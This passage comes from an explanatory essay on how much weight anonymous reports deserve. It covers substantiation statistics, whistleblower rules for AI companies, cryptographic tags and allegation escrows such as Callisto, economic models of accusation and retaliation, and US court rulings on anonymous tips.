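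Investigators substantiate a report when they find it at least partly correct. At the median organisation, they substantiated 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones. If substantiation were the same as truth, the odds that a report is true would be 1 to 1 for a named report and about 0.52 to 1 for an anonymous one. If both kinds of allegation were also equally plausible beforehand, an anonymous report would have about half the likelihood ratio of a named one.

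In the running example, the ratio would fall from 20 to about 10.3, and four independent anonymous reports would give a 53% probability of danger instead of 94%. This discount is large, but much less severe than that of a reputation system, which gives newcomers zero weight.

The comparison between web reports and hotline calls doesn't suggest that anonymity makes reports worse. At the median organisation, 71% of web reports were anonymous, compared with 50% of hotline calls. Yet organisations substantiated 39% of web reports and 33% of hotline calls.

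### Why substantiation rates are a biased measure of truth

Let π be the share of reports that are true, d the chance that investigators confirm a true report, and e the chance that they wrongly confirm a false one. The substantiation rate is then

s = πd + (1 − π)e

The statistics include only s, which is 50% for named reports and 34% for anonymous ones. Anonymous reports may be true less often, or investigators may confirm a smaller share of the true ones. If e is zero and 60% of both kinds are true, investigators confirm 83% of true named reports and 57% of true anonymous ones. If they instead confirm 83% of true reports of both kinds, 60% of named reports are true but only 41% of anonymous ones.

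Anonymous reports probably have a lower d. An investigator may need to ask which invoice the reporter meant, but at the median organisation only 31% of anonymous reporters logged back in or called again, which was NAVEX's highest figure in five years.

The type of allegation matters too. Investigators substantiated 83% of reports of imminent threats, of which only 7% were anonymous, but only 32% of discrimination reports, of which 40% were anonymous. A threat often leaves a message or a witness, while discrimination usually depends on someone's motives. If anonymity made no difference within each type, this mix alone would produce rates of about 54% for named reports and 49% for anonymous ones. It could therefore explain perhaps five of the 16 points between them. (This is a rough comparison, because the 16 points come from medians across organisations.)

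Reports of retaliation had the lowest rate, at 16%. Some of the other 84% may still have been true, because a manager who wants to punish an employee can usually give another reason.

NAVEX also leaves out cases that investigators closed for insufficient information. Suppose an organisation receives 100 anonymous reports and closes 40 of them for this reason. If it substantiates 34% of the other 60, it has confirmed about 20 of the 100 reports it received. Nobody knows how many of the 40 were true, and anonymous reports are probably more likely than named ones to be closed for insufficient information.

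These biases matter most if a system scores reporters by how often their reports are substantiated. Under the earlier formula for estimating accuracy, someone who files two true reports that nobody can prove gets an estimate of 1/4, compared with 1/2 for someone with no record. The system would rate the whistleblower as less reliable because she reported the kind of wrongdoing that leaves little evidence.

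### Tip lines without filters

Removing every filter can also leave genuine reports unread. A Texas law that took effect in September 2021 let private citizens sue anyone who helped a woman get an abortion after about six weeks of pregnancy. The campaign group Texas Right to Life had set up a website for anonymous tips about violations. TikTok and Reddit users filled it with invented tips, some about fictional characters, and a programmer published a script that submitted them automatically.

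The group said it had expected this, and it apparently blocked some of the senders. The site closed because its providers objected to it, not because of the flood. The hosting company GoDaddy withdrew its service because the site collected information about people without their consent. After another provider objected as well, the group redirected visitors to its main page.

In January 2025 the US Office of Personnel Management, which sets employment policy for the federal government, gave agencies a notice telling employees to report disguised diversity programmes to an email inbox within ten days. Anyone could write to the address, and opponents urged one another to send it junk. The office doesn't appear to have published how it sorted the messages or how many were genuine, so the damage is hard to judge.

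Both floods were political protests against the tip line itself, like the calls about UFOs to the immigration hotline. Such jokes are easy to discard, but plausible reports written by a language model would take far longer to check, as the curl maintainers found.

A filter that removes some genuine reports can be worth using when an office receives more reports than it can read. Suppose an office receives ten genuine reports and 5,000 fakes, and has time to read 500. If it picks at random, it will read one genuine report on average. A filter that removes 99% of the fakes and 30% of the genuine reports leaves 50 fakes and seven genuine reports, and the office can read them all. Without the fakes, the office could have read all ten genuine reports, and the same filter would have removed three of them.

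An operator could leave strict checks off in normal times and turn them on when reports exceed what its staff can read. But a guilty target could flood the channel just before an insider was likely to report, so that the insider would face the strict checks. The operator can limit the damage by reading a random sample of the reports that the filter rejects, which would also let it estimate how many genuine ones it is losing.

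### Anonymous reporting inside AI companies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires some AI developers to give certain employees an anonymous channel for reporting inside the company. The requirement covers companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Employees can use the channel if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The company must send an employee who reports monthly updates on its investigation, and must share the reports with its directors at least quarterly, except any director whom a report accuses.

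SB 53 also forbids retaliation against employees who report to the company, the state attorney general or a federal authority, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover contractors or most other engineers. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees, but mainly when they report a suspected breach of the law, and a dangerous AI system may not involve one.

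Protected employees are also easier to identify because there are so few of them. If 12 people work on safety testing and only three of them read a certain result, an anonymous report about that result leaves the company with three suspects. The monthly updates help the investigation, but in answering each follow-up question, the reporter may reveal something that only one of the three could know.

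In November 2025, the EU's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, opened a channel for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. People can report anonymously in any official EU language and receive replies through a secure inbox. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people, including contractors and former employees, who report breaches of the act that they learned of through their work. It also covers anonymous reporters whose employers later identify them. But the directive lets each member state decide whether companies and national authorities must accept anonymous reports.

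The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it appears to still be pending in Congress. Under the bill, employees and contractors who suffer retaliation for reporting AI security flaws or dangers could complain to the Department of Labor and then go to court. The bill would not require anyone to set up an anonymous channel.

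None of these measures specifies how much weight an anonymous report should carry or how the recipient should handle a flood of reports. SB 53 doesn't specify how a company should check that an anonymous message comes from one of its own employees, or that five messages come from five different employees. A staff login would allow both checks, but it would also give the company the reporter's name.

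## Anonymous reports that can be counted once per person

A company can use cryptography instead of a staff login to check that every message came from someone on its staff list and that no two came from the same credential, without learning whose credentials were used.

### An identity server that never sees the report

Wozniak, Rossberg and Schaefer (2012), in *Towards Trustworthy Mobile Social Networking Services for Disaster Response*, proposed an early version for disasters. People report trapped victims or new hazards, and witnesses nearby vote on whether each report is true. One server knows who people are, and another collects the votes. Before she votes, a witness sends the identity server a hash of the report, a short code that doesn't reveal the text. The server checks who she is and returns a signed ticket containing

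v = h(identity, h(report), K)

where h is the hash function and K is a key that only the identity server knows. The same person always gets the same v for the same report, so the second server can reject a repeat vote without learning her name.

If the two servers cooperate, however, they can calculate v for every registered person until one matches. Wozniak and colleagues wanted the authorities to be able to do this when prosecuting crimes, and expected it to take significant effort. But for a company with 200 employees, it takes at most 200 hashes, which a laptop can calculate in well under a second.

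### A tag that only the reporter can calculate

The reporter is safer if she holds the secret herself:

1. An issuer, which may be her employer or an outside body, checks once that she is eligible. Her phone picks a secret number s and gives the issuer only a public key, gˢ. Here g is a fixed value in a number system where nobody can feasibly work back from gˢ to s.
2. The issuer publishes the list of eligible public keys.
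3. When she reports someone, her phone converts the target's name into a value h in the same number system and calculates the tag hˢ.
4. The phone adds a proof that the s in the tag is also the secret behind one of the listed keys, without showing which key.
5. The operator checks the proof and compares the tag with those on earlier reports about the same target. If it finds the tag there, the same credential has already reported that target.

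A different target gives a different h and so a different tag. Without s, nobody knows a practical way to tell whether two such tags were made with the same secret, or which listed key a tag belongs to. Personhood credentials can use the same method, with the name of a service in place of the target's name.

Step 4 developed in stages. Rivest, Shamir and Tauman introduced the *ring signature* in *How to Leak a Secret* (2001). The signer combines her own private key with other people's public keys. Anyone can check that a member of the group signed, but not which one, and the other members don't have to agree or even know. However, one member could sign five messages and they would look like the work of five people. In 2004, Liu, Wei and Wong published the *linkable ring signature*, which adds a tag that repeats when someone signs again with the same key.

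A *zero-knowledge proof* is a more general tool that lets someone prove a statement is true without revealing anything else. The early linkable ring signatures grew with the size of the group, but some zero-knowledge proofs stay short even for a list of millions. World ID, the iris-scanning scheme described earlier, has used such a proof with a separate tag for each application or action. Google Wallet began using zero-knowledge proofs in 2025 to let people prove their age, which doesn't require counting anyone.

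The method needs one standard identifier for each target. If a reporter could enter either a phone number or an email address, she would get two tags for the same target and could report that person twice. Lost phones cause a similar problem, because a replacement credential has a new secret and so produces new tags. The issuer can cancel the old key, but the operator can't tell which earlier reports came from it.

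### Five tags from 200 employees

Suppose an issuer enrols all 200 employees of a company, and seven reports arrive in a month. The tags below are shortened.

| Report | Target | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finance director | 41c |
| 2 | Finance director | 9e7 |
| 3 | Finance director | d05 |
| 4 | Finance director | 9e7 |
| 5 | Finance director | 2b8 |
| 6 | Finance director | f63 |
| 7 | Head of sales | 70a |

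Reports 2 and 4 came from the same credential, so the accusations against the finance director came from five credentials. Report 7 may have come from one of those five or from any of the other 195. If each employee has only one credential, a single liar can't produce all five tags.

But the five employees may not have witnessed anything independently. One may have told the other four about an invoice, or the head of sales could have ordered his assistants to report or borrowed their unlocked phones to do it himself. Five versions of one person's story are worth no more than one report, but their tags look the same as those of five independent witnesses.

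### Sealing reports until they match

Counting reports doesn't help if everyone waits for somebody else to report first. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) calls this the first-mover disadvantage and proposes an *allegation escrow* to reduce it. A victim of harassment gives her complaint to a trusted intermediary, who passes it to the authorities only after receiving at least one more complaint about the same person. The paper also considers this method for corporate and public whistleblowing.

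Callisto, an American non-profit, built an escrow for sexual assault. In the version that Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Callisto*, described, a match sends the reports to lawyers, and until then nobody at Callisto can read them. It works like this:

1. The user identifies the perpetrator by something unambiguous, such as a phone number or a social media address.
2. Callisto's key servers help her browser convert this into a long random-looking value, without learning whom she named. The same identifier always gives the same value.
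3. The browser uses the value to derive a label and a straight line, y = ax + k.
4. It locks her report with k and submits the label, the locked report and a single point on the line. Her user number determines which point.
5. When two reports have the same label, lawyers combine the two points to recover the line, and with it k.

For example, let the line be y = 3x + 7. User 2 submits the point (2, 13), and infinitely many lines pass through it. When user 5 submits (5, 22), only one line passes through both points, and it gives k = 7. If user 2 reports the same man again, her browser produces the same point, so the lawyers learn nothing new. One account can't create a match by filing twice, although a person with two accounts could.

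The key servers are necessary because phone numbers are easy to guess. An attacker who stole their key could try the phone number of every likely perpetrator and find out who is named in the database. Callisto therefore divides the key between two servers with different administrators and limits how many requests the servers will answer.

Sealing the reports also makes them more likely to be independent, since nobody can read an earlier complaint and copy it. But sealing can't stop two people from agreeing on a lie and filing it separately. Callisto relies on its lawyers to notice false reports when they review a match.

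### Callisto's use and results

An escrow can only match people who use it. Suppose a perpetrator harms six students, and each has an independent 10% chance of entering his name. A student who does enter it has a 41% chance that at least one of the other five does too. If the escrow required five matching reports, her chance would fall to about one in 2,200. Callisto uses a threshold of two. (The next section covers how a threshold changes people's willingness to accuse.)

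The figure of six victims comes from Callisto, which has long claimed that repeat offenders commit about 90% of college assaults, an average of six each. CU Independent's *Anonymous repeat offender detection service connects survivors* (2023) traced the claim to a disputed study by the psychologist David Lisak, which critics fault for not focusing on college students. Callisto acknowledged the criticism but maintained that serial offenders commit the vast majority of assaults. If they commit a smaller share, more Callisto users will never be matched.

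Callisto's first version sent matched reports to the university. WGBH's *a tech based tool to address campus sexual assault* (2017) reported that about half of those who logged in wrote a record, 20% made a formal report and 30% chose the matching option. According to the New York Health Foundation, which funded part of the work, the site had 3,528 visitors in the 2018–19 academic year, who created 280 records and "submitted into a match" 87 of them. That phrase could mean that the 87 records found a match or only that they entered the matching system. The second seems more likely, because 87 is 31% of 280, close to the 30% reported in 2017.

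Callisto has also claimed a large effect on reporting. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) cites its figures from 13 universities. Survivors who visited their university's Callisto site were five times as likely to report as those who didn't, and the average delay before reporting fell from 11 months to four. Callisto's *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault* puts the increase in reporting at six times. These comparisons are weak evidence that the site caused the change, because people who look up a reporting site are probably already more inclined to report.

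In 2019 Callisto ended its partnerships with universities. Some administrators had found the matching of limited use because they were concerned about perpetrators from outside their institution. The current service, Callisto Vault, matches across institutions and lets survivors decide what to do. West Virginia University tells its students that Vault doesn't report to the university or the police. A match therefore leads to a conversation with a lawyer, not directly to action against the accused.

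By November 2025, anyone in the United States with an active .edu email address could open an account, according to Callisto. That includes staff as well as students, and the perpetrator doesn't have to belong to a university. Requiring the address is an easy way to check eligibility, but it only loosely limits how many accounts one person can open, because some people have addresses at two universities.

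There is little evidence about how Vault's matches turn out. In Harris's *Interview with Tracy DeTomasi (Callisto)* (2023), DeTomasi, who runs Callisto, said that about 15% of entries in the pilot had matched, but did not say how many entries there were. She also said the encryption makes success hard to measure, because Callisto has no access to the survivors' identities and doesn't talk to those who match. For the same reasons, an outsider can't easily find out how many matches were based on false reports.

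### An escrow that no single organisation controls

A powerful target could pressure a single organisation that held the reports. Arun and colleagues therefore divide each report among several independent organisations, called escrows, which might be in different countries. A majority of escrows must cooperate to open a report, and any smaller group cannot learn who the accuser or the accused is.

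Reporters choose their own thresholds. If three people accuse the same target with thresholds of two, three and five, the escrows release nothing. If a fourth person then accuses the target with a threshold of three, the escrows release every report except the one with a threshold of five. Arun and colleagues suggest that someone accusing an employer or a government might want 50 fellow accusers, or even 5,000.

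A guilty target can probe any escrow by filing a complaint against himself to see whether it matches. If reporters can choose their own thresholds, he could ask for a million matches so that the escrows would never open his report. The design prevents this by comparing two reports only when both are waiting for the same number of further matches. His probe is then as likely to be opened as the report it matches. When the escrows open a report, they give the reporter's real name to an authority, such as the police. This should discourage liars who fear prosecution.

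One person can still be counted more than once, because each user receives several one-time keys (ten a year in the paper's example) and the matching step treats each key as a separate reporter. An attacker could file four complaints about himself to force the release of a victim's report that has a threshold of five. The authority would see his name four times, but it would also see the victim's. A tag for each pair of reporter and target, as in the 200-employee example, would let the escrows reject his second complaint.

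The prototype ran on up to nine servers around the world. Registering a key took tens of seconds, which is acceptable for something people do every few months, and the work needed for each report didn't grow with the number already stored. Rajan and colleagues objected that people don't easily trust a collective, and that whoever registers users learns who is likely to report. Arun and colleagues would address the second objection by registering everyone early, for instance when they join a company.

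Neither system suits a witness who must stay anonymous permanently. Arun and colleagues' escrows reveal her name after a match, and Callisto's lawyers receive her contact details. An operator could instead count tags and release only the reports' text, but it could then no longer deter liars by threatening to name them.

### Reputation and bonds without a name

Tags that can't be linked across targets also prevent a reporter from building up a record. *AnonRep* (Zhai, Wolinsky and colleagues, 2016) carries a score from one anonymous message to the next. Several servers hold the users' scores in encrypted form. In each round, the servers take turns shuffling the list, and every user gets a new pseudonym attached to her score. She posts under that pseudonym, and readers rate the post using linkable ring signatures, which prevent anyone from rating it twice. The servers then update the scores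 and reverse the shuffle.

The users stay anonymous if at least one server keeps its part of the shuffle secret. In tests with 10,000 users, the scheme produced a rating in less than ten seconds. But a score can identify its owner. If only two of the 200 employees have a high enough score to be believed, one of them must have written any trusted report. The scheme also doesn't help the accountant in the previous section, who will only ever file one report.

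The Rate-Limiting Nullifier is an existing scheme that uses deposits, designed by developers in the Ethereum cryptocurrency community to stop anonymous spam. It uses a line in the same way as Callisto. Each member pays a deposit when she joins, and each message she sends discloses one point on a line. The line changes every period, but its intercept is always her secret. One point reveals nothing about the secret, but if she sends a second message in the same period, anyone can calculate the secret from the two points and claim her deposit.

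An operator could draw a new line for each target instead of each period, so that anyone who reported the same target twice would lose the money. This would punish honest mistakes harshly. A witness who sent a corrected version of her report would disclose her secret, and anyone could then use it to recognise all her other reports.

The scheme penalizes repeated reports, but a bond, as described earlier, has to penalize false ones. Chaum's electronic cash, proposed in the 1980s, could do this. A bank signs a digital coin without seeing its serial number, so it can't later tell who bought the coin. A reporter could lodge a $100 coin with her report. If the judge upheld the report, she would receive a new coin through an anonymous inbox. All the coins would need the same value, and many people would have to buy them for other reasons, because if only five people in a company bought coins, the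 search for the reporter could be narrowed to those five.

### How anonymous reporters can still be found

A perfect ring signature hides the accountant among 200 employees, but if only six people handled the false invoices, the finance director will suspect only those six. The count makes this worse, because five different tags on reports about the invoices show that five of the six reported him, so each is 83% likely to have done so. He can also punish all six without knowing who reported him.

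A report's wording can also help identify its author. One report may show that its author works in billing, and another, about a different target, that its author works on Tuesday nights. If both contain the same unusual phrase and only one person works in billing on Tuesday nights, a reader could identify her even though the tags on her reports can't be linked. A form with fixed choices reveals less about the author, but it also makes the report harder to check.

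Network traffic can also identify a reporter. If an employee downloads the reporting software the day after an incident, her employer may guess why. Arun and colleagues recommend bundling the software with common programs, connecting through Tor and having the escrows file decoy reports at random times.

A dishonest issuer can invent accusers, for example by adding 20 fake employees to the list. It can also identify a suspected whistleblower by sending her a special list in which every key but hers is fake, so any valid proof made with that list must be hers. Publishing a single list helps with both problems, because employees can compare copies and notice that a company of 200 has 220 keys, though they can't easily tell which 20 are fake unless the list includes names. The issuer must also never generate the secrets, or it could calculate everyone's tags.

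An attacker can also rent real credentials. Suppose he pays five employees to accuse a new target every month. Their tags differ for each target, so the operator can't see that the same five credentials are used each time, and methods that look for groups of accounts with shared targets stop working. A second tag, calculated from the secret, the year and a number from one to ten, would limit each credential to ten reports a year, but the operator still wouldn't know which reports came from the same five people.

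Finally, the finance director could use the tags to find out who reported him. If he obtains the five tags, he can order every employee to calculate a tag for his name. The 195 who did not report him can show that their tags don't match, and the other five cannot. The operator should therefore keep the tags private, and the phone should store the secret in hardware that won't display it or the tags. Even then, he could make each of his six suspects file a test report in front of him and watch for a message that the system has rejected a duplicate. To protect them, the system has to acknowledge a repeat report exactly as it acknowledges a first one.

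## What a given weight of reports should be allowed to trigger

An employer that receives five valid tags knows that five credentials were used to accuse the finance director. It still has to decide whether to check his invoices, suspend him or call the police. If he is innocent, some of these responses would harm him much more than others, so they need different amounts of evidence.

### A threshold for each action

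Let p be the probability that the target is dangerous, H the harm of acting against an innocent target, and L the loss from ignoring a dangerous one. Acting costs (1 − p)H on average, and doing nothing costs pL. Acting is therefore better if

p > H / (H + L)

Suppose a discreet look at some invoices does 1 unit of harm if the person is innocent, while ignoring a dangerous person does 99. An inquiry is then justified once the probability that the person is dangerous reaches 1%. If disabling an innocent target does 900 units of harm and ignoring a dangerous one does 100, the operator needs a 90% probability that the target is dangerous.

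The table applies both thresholds to the running example, in which 1 target in 10,000 is dangerous, and adds a detailed insider report with a likelihood ratio of 200.

| Reports received | Probability of danger | Inquiry? | Disable the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary report | 0.2% | No | No |
| One detailed insider report | 2% | Yes | No |
| Four ordinary reports, independent | 94% | Yes | Yes |
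| Four ordinary reports, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of an error that fools everyone | 1.6% | Yes | No |

Reaching a 90% probability that the target is a threat takes a combined likelihood ratio of about 90,000. Reports alone can supply that only if fewer than 1 in 90,000 harmless targets suffer a forgery or conspiracy that makes everyone report them. An operator can't rule out forgery or conspiracy that confidently when the target has enemies. After the insider's report, the operator needs further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 450, and it should come from a source the reporters couldn't control.

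Even the low threshold can be abused. Suppose that, among a million targets, insiders report 20 of the 100 dangerous ones and 1,000 harmless ones. The inquiries do 1,000 units of harm and prevent 1,980 units of loss. If an attacker gets another 1,000 harmless people investigated, the harm exceeds the loss prevented.

The formula also treats the value of a report as fixed, but offenders and witnesses behave differently once they know what a report can trigger.

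### How pooled accusations lose their value

In *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2020) modelled this response. A manager has two opportunities to commit an offence, and a different employee would witness each one. Each employee then accuses him or stays silent, and a judge who sees only the accusations decides whether to punish him.

The manager weighs his gain from each offence against the risk of punishment. An employee wants a guilty manager punished, but she may also like him or hold a grudge. If she accuses him and he escapes punishment, he retaliates.

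Pei and Strulovici compare two rules. Under *pooled* judging, the judge punishes the manager if sure enough that he committed at least one offence. Under *separate* judging, the judge must be sure enough about a particular offence. If two offences are independent and each is 80% likely, the chance of at least one is 96%. With a 90% standard of proof, only the pooled rule leads to punishment. The threshold formula above is also a pooled rule, because it depends only on the overall probability that the target is dangerous.

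If the punishment is severe compared with the gain from an offence, pooled judging undermines itself:

1. The judge punishes only after two accusations, and even then only sometimes. If one accusation could be enough, two would bring certain punishment, and no manager would risk an offence. A rational judge would then disbelieve every accusation, which would make offending safe again.
2. The manager commits at most one offence, because a second would give the other employee something to report.
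3. An employee who saw an offence therefore knows that her colleague did not see one. She expects to be the only accuser and to face retaliation. An employee who saw nothing thinks her colleague may have seen something, so a false accusation looks safer to her.
4. Innocent managers attract accusations almost as often as guilty ones, so accusations no longer deter anyone.

A small difference in expectations is enough to cause this. Let x be the chance that an accusation leads to punishment, and suppose retaliation is a loss of 1 to the accuser. She accuses the manager only if she values his punishment at more than (1 − x)/x. That threshold is 99 for an employee who saw an offence and puts x at 1 in 100, but 89 for one who saw nothing and puts x at 1 in 90. Even if witnessing the offence adds 10 to the value an employee places on punishment, she is no more likely to accuse him than one who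 saw nothing.

As the punishment grows, the likelihood ratio of two accusations approaches 1, and the share of managers who offend approaches the standard of proof. With a 90% standard, nearly 90% of managers offend. A 10% standard would keep the share below 10%, but nine in ten of the managers punished would be innocent. Adding witnesses makes each one more likely to accuse the manager and makes their combined accusations even less informative.

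### When separate judging does better

When each offence is judged separately, an accusation about one doesn't affect the verdict on the other, and two accusations make punishment exactly twice as likely as one. The manager then has no reason to limit himself to a single offence. What an employee saw no longer changes what she expects her colleague to do, so honest witnesses are no longer at a disadvantage. In the 2020 model, a severe enough punishment makes accusations almost perfectly informative and offences very rare.

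That result relies on strong grudges being extremely rare. A revised version, Pei and Strulovici (2021), allows them to be more common. The likelihood ratio of an accusation under separate judging then approaches a fixed number, R, which is lower when more people are prone to false accusations. Let w be the largest share of punished managers that society will allow to be innocent. Separate judging leads to fewer offences if

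R > 1 + (1 − w) / 2w

If w is 10%, R must exceed 5.5. With R at 20, the paper's formulas give about 0.49 offences per manager under separate judging and 0.90 under the pooled rule. If w is 1%, R must exceed 50.5, so with R still at 20 the pooled rule does better, with 0.99 offences per manager against 1.28 under separate judging. Neither rule deters much at this limit, because testimony alone is too weak to support such a strict limit on wrongful punishment.

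Judging each offence separately can also look unjust. Suppose the standard of proof is 50% and a manager has almost certainly committed one of two offences, each with a probability of 49.5%. He goes free, while a manager who is 51% likely to have committed a single offence is punished. A human judge might struggle to stick to that rule.

### Milder punishments and secret accusations

Pei and Strulovici also found that a milder punishment can reduce offending under the pooled rule. When the punishment is in an intermediate range, one accusation is sometimes enough to convict. A manager who risks one offence may then have little reason not to commit both, so an employee who saw an offence expects her colleague to have seen one too. This encourages honest accusations and discourages false ones. If retaliation is severe enough, few managers offend, but those who do commit several offences. The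 right range of punishment depends on how much managers gain from offending, which the operator may not know.

Secret accusations, such as those in an allegation escrow, protect a lone accuser from retaliation. Pei and Strulovici worry that they protect a liar equally well. Someone with a grudge can file a false accusation at no risk and wait for another person to file a matching one. If the secret might leak, accusers again fear retaliation, which is the problem secrecy was meant to solve.

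A simplified version of the model shows how weak the evidence from a risk-free accusation might be. Suppose employees face no retaliation, their personal feelings about the manager follow a standard normal distribution, and seeing an offence shifts those feelings by one standard deviation. An employee then accuses a guilty manager 84% of the time and an innocent one 50% of the time, a likelihood ratio of only 1.7. Real escrow users may be far more scrupulous, but a match between two such reports would be weak evidence.

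### Which assumptions fit an automated system

The model fits a company's misconduct system fairly well because a manager can learn the rule, has much to lose, and often knows who could have seen him. Software can also keep judgments separate more easily than a human judge can.

The model fits a blocklist badly because losing a ten-cent account is not a severe punishment for a spammer, and he can't easily retaliate against a mail server. The model also gives each witness one identity and leaves out logs, bank records and other independent evidence. It describes people who understand the rule and one another's incentives, but they may need years to reach that understanding after a new system starts.

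It still helps to distinguish reports of the same act from reports of different acts. When three hundred people report the same fraudulent message, the operator can combine their evidence about it. An operator could also pool ten vague complaints about ten different acts to open an inquiry, but require proof of at least one particular act before imposing a serious penalty. The model has only one level of punishment, so it doesn't prove that this approach would work, but it does give a reason not to let vague complaints add up to a ban.

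### Responses that reveal the reporter

Even an inquiry can expose a witness. If the company checks invoices only after a complaint, the finance director knows from the check that somebody complained. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, studied what happens when the accused can threaten the likely reporter in advance.

In their model, an official decides whether to be corrupt, and one witness decides whether to report him. The authority intervenes with probability σ₁ after a report and σ₀ without one. The official can't see the report, but he can see whether the authority intervenes, and he threatens to punish the witness if it does.

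If the authority never intervenes without a report (σ₀ = 0), an intervention proves to the wrongdoer that the witness reported him. He can then keep her silent with a harsh enough threat, and because no intervention follows, he never has to carry it out. If the authority sometimes intervenes without a report, he has to carry out the threat even against a witness who stayed silent, which leaves him worse off and gives her less reason to obey.

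The ratio σ₁/σ₀ measures how much an intervention reveals about whether she reported him. Suppose the official thought there was a 10% chance that she would. An intervention raises that to about 52% if the ratio is 9.7, and to 100% if σ₀ is zero.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel give an example in which a corrupt official gains 5 from corruption and loses 10 if the authority intervenes. By their formulas, the best policy is to intervene after 50% of reports and in about 5.2% of cases without a report. An authority that responded to every report would need to raise the rate of intervention without a report only to about 5.4%, so it could protect the witness without ignoring genuine reports. The published version, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), keeps the conclusion that an authority too responsive to reports stops receiving them.

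This conflicts with a fully predictable threshold. If the operator always acts when the probability is above H/(H + L) and never when it is below, an observant target can infer the report from the action. The operator can partly resolve the conflict by publishing the probabilities of an inquiry and selecting individual cases at random. An auditor could check the selections afterwards.

Random checks also do some harm to innocent people. Checking 5% of the million targets in the running example would do about 50,000 units of harm, while the 100 dangerous ones could cause only 9,900 units of loss. Random checks make more sense for 200 managers whose employees fear them than for every account on a social network. Disabling accounts at random makes no sense, because each mistake does 900 units of harm.

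Chassang and Padró i Miquel warn that deniability also helps malicious witnesses. They show that an authority can't conclude anything certain about the amount of corruption from the number of complaints under a single policy, since silence may mean honesty or fear. But it can learn something by raising σ₀ and σ₁ in the same proportion. If the model holds and the share of officials facing complaints then falls from 30% to 18%, at least 12% of all officials have stopped being corrupt.

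### Evidence from accountants and garment workers

Britain's Financial Reporting Review Panel, which examined company accounts, originally investigated only after complaints. Around 2005 it also began checking some companies without a complaint. Chassang and Padró i Miquel report that complaints then rose from about four a year to about 50. Auditors may have felt safer complaining because a check no longer implied that one of them had done so. The researchers call the case a suggestive anecdote with other possible explanations.

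A field experiment gives better evidence. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer by phone about their direct supervisors. VoxDev gives the sample as 2,245 workers. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said, so a supervisor who saw a recorded complaint couldn't be sure that the worker had made it. The last column is calculated from the other two.

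| Type of behaviour | Share reporting it when asked directly | Increase with random recording | Resulting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% | 5.9% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% | 6.7% |
| Threats | 9.9% | 45% | 14.4% |

The operator knows how many automatic complaints to expect, so it can subtract them from the total. If it records every "yes" and 20% of "no" answers as complaints, and 28% of all records are complaints, then 10% of workers said yes. It still can't tell which complaints are real, so a recorded complaint justifies an inquiry at most.

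According to a later abstract of the study by González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues, building rapport and leaving out information about workers' teams did not increase reporting. This suggests that workers wanted to be able to deny a complaint, and that collecting less information about them was not enough. The study compares reporting rates, so it doesn't prove that every additional complaint was true.

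### What American courts require of an anonymous tip

American courts have had to decide what the police may do after an anonymous accusation. A search warrant requires "probable cause", while a brief stop requires only "reasonable suspicion", a lower standard. The Supreme Court has never set a fixed percentage for either, but the principle behind them is that a more serious intrusion needs stronger evidence.

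In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police received an anonymous letter saying that Mrs Gates would drive to Florida, and that her husband would fly down a few days later and drive back with drugs in the car. Police confirmed that he flew to Florida, joined a woman in a hotel room registered to his wife, and set off north by car the next morning. The Court held that the letter alone would not have justified a warrant, but that the letter and the observations together did. It adopted a test based on all the circumstances, replacing a stricter one that had required separate proof of the informant's honesty and of how the informant knew.

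Critics object that most of the confirmed facts were innocent. A neighbour with a grudge could also have known the couple's travel plans, so the details were better evidence that the writer knew the couple than that the couple were smuggling drugs. The letter also said the wife would fly home, but she left in the car with her husband, an error Justice Stevens stressed in his dissent. The strongest evidence was probably the odd journey, a flight to Florida followed almost immediately by a very long drive home.

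In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), police received an anonymous tip that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop had a gun. Officers found someone who matched the description, saw nothing suspicious, searched him and found a gun. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled the search illegal. A tip must be "reliable in its assertion of illegality", and the matching description didn't show that this one was, because anyone who could see the bus stop could have described his shirt. The Court refused to make an exception for guns, because anyone could then have a person searched by making an anonymous call. It left open whether a greater danger, such as a bomb, might justify a search on less evidence.

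In *Navarette v. California* (2014), a 911 caller said a pickup truck had just run her off the road. She gave its model, number plate, location and direction. An officer found the truck about 18 minutes later, followed it for roughly five minutes without seeing any bad driving, and stopped it. The Court upheld the stop five to four. The majority relied on the caller's claim to be an eyewitness, the speed of her report, and the fact that 911 calls can be recorded and traced, which might deter liars.

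In dissent, Justice Scalia called the majority's reasoning a "freedom-destroying cocktail". He argued that the truck's location proved nothing about the alleged offence, that a caller might not know her call was traceable, and that five minutes of normal driving counted against the tip. The last objection applies to automated systems, which should lower their estimate of the danger when an inquiry finds nothing. The majority's point about tracing applies less well, because favouring traceable reports would give the least weight to the reporters with the most to fear.

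### A staged procedure

The thresholds, the economic models and the cases support a procedure with four steps:

1. *A report opens an inquiry.* The operator traces the report to its origin and looks for records that could confirm or contradict it. It imposes no penalty, and where a witness might face retaliation, it mixes the inquiry with routine checks.
2. *Independent evidence supports a designation.* The operator designates the target a threat only if it finds corroboration of the dangerous act itself. Confirming the target's address or travel plans isn't enough, and neither are more reports.
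3. *A person authorises serious action.* She sees the original evidence, including anything in the target's favour, and can refuse.
4. *The target can answer.* He learns what he is supposed to have done, sees as much of the evidence as is safe, and can appeal to someone who did not make the decision.

The accountant's report would lead the company to compare its bills with the laboratory's records. If the laboratory has no record of the tests, the company can show the finance director the discrepancy without revealing that anyone complained. Independent evidence therefore protects the finance director from a false accusation and the accountant from being exposed.

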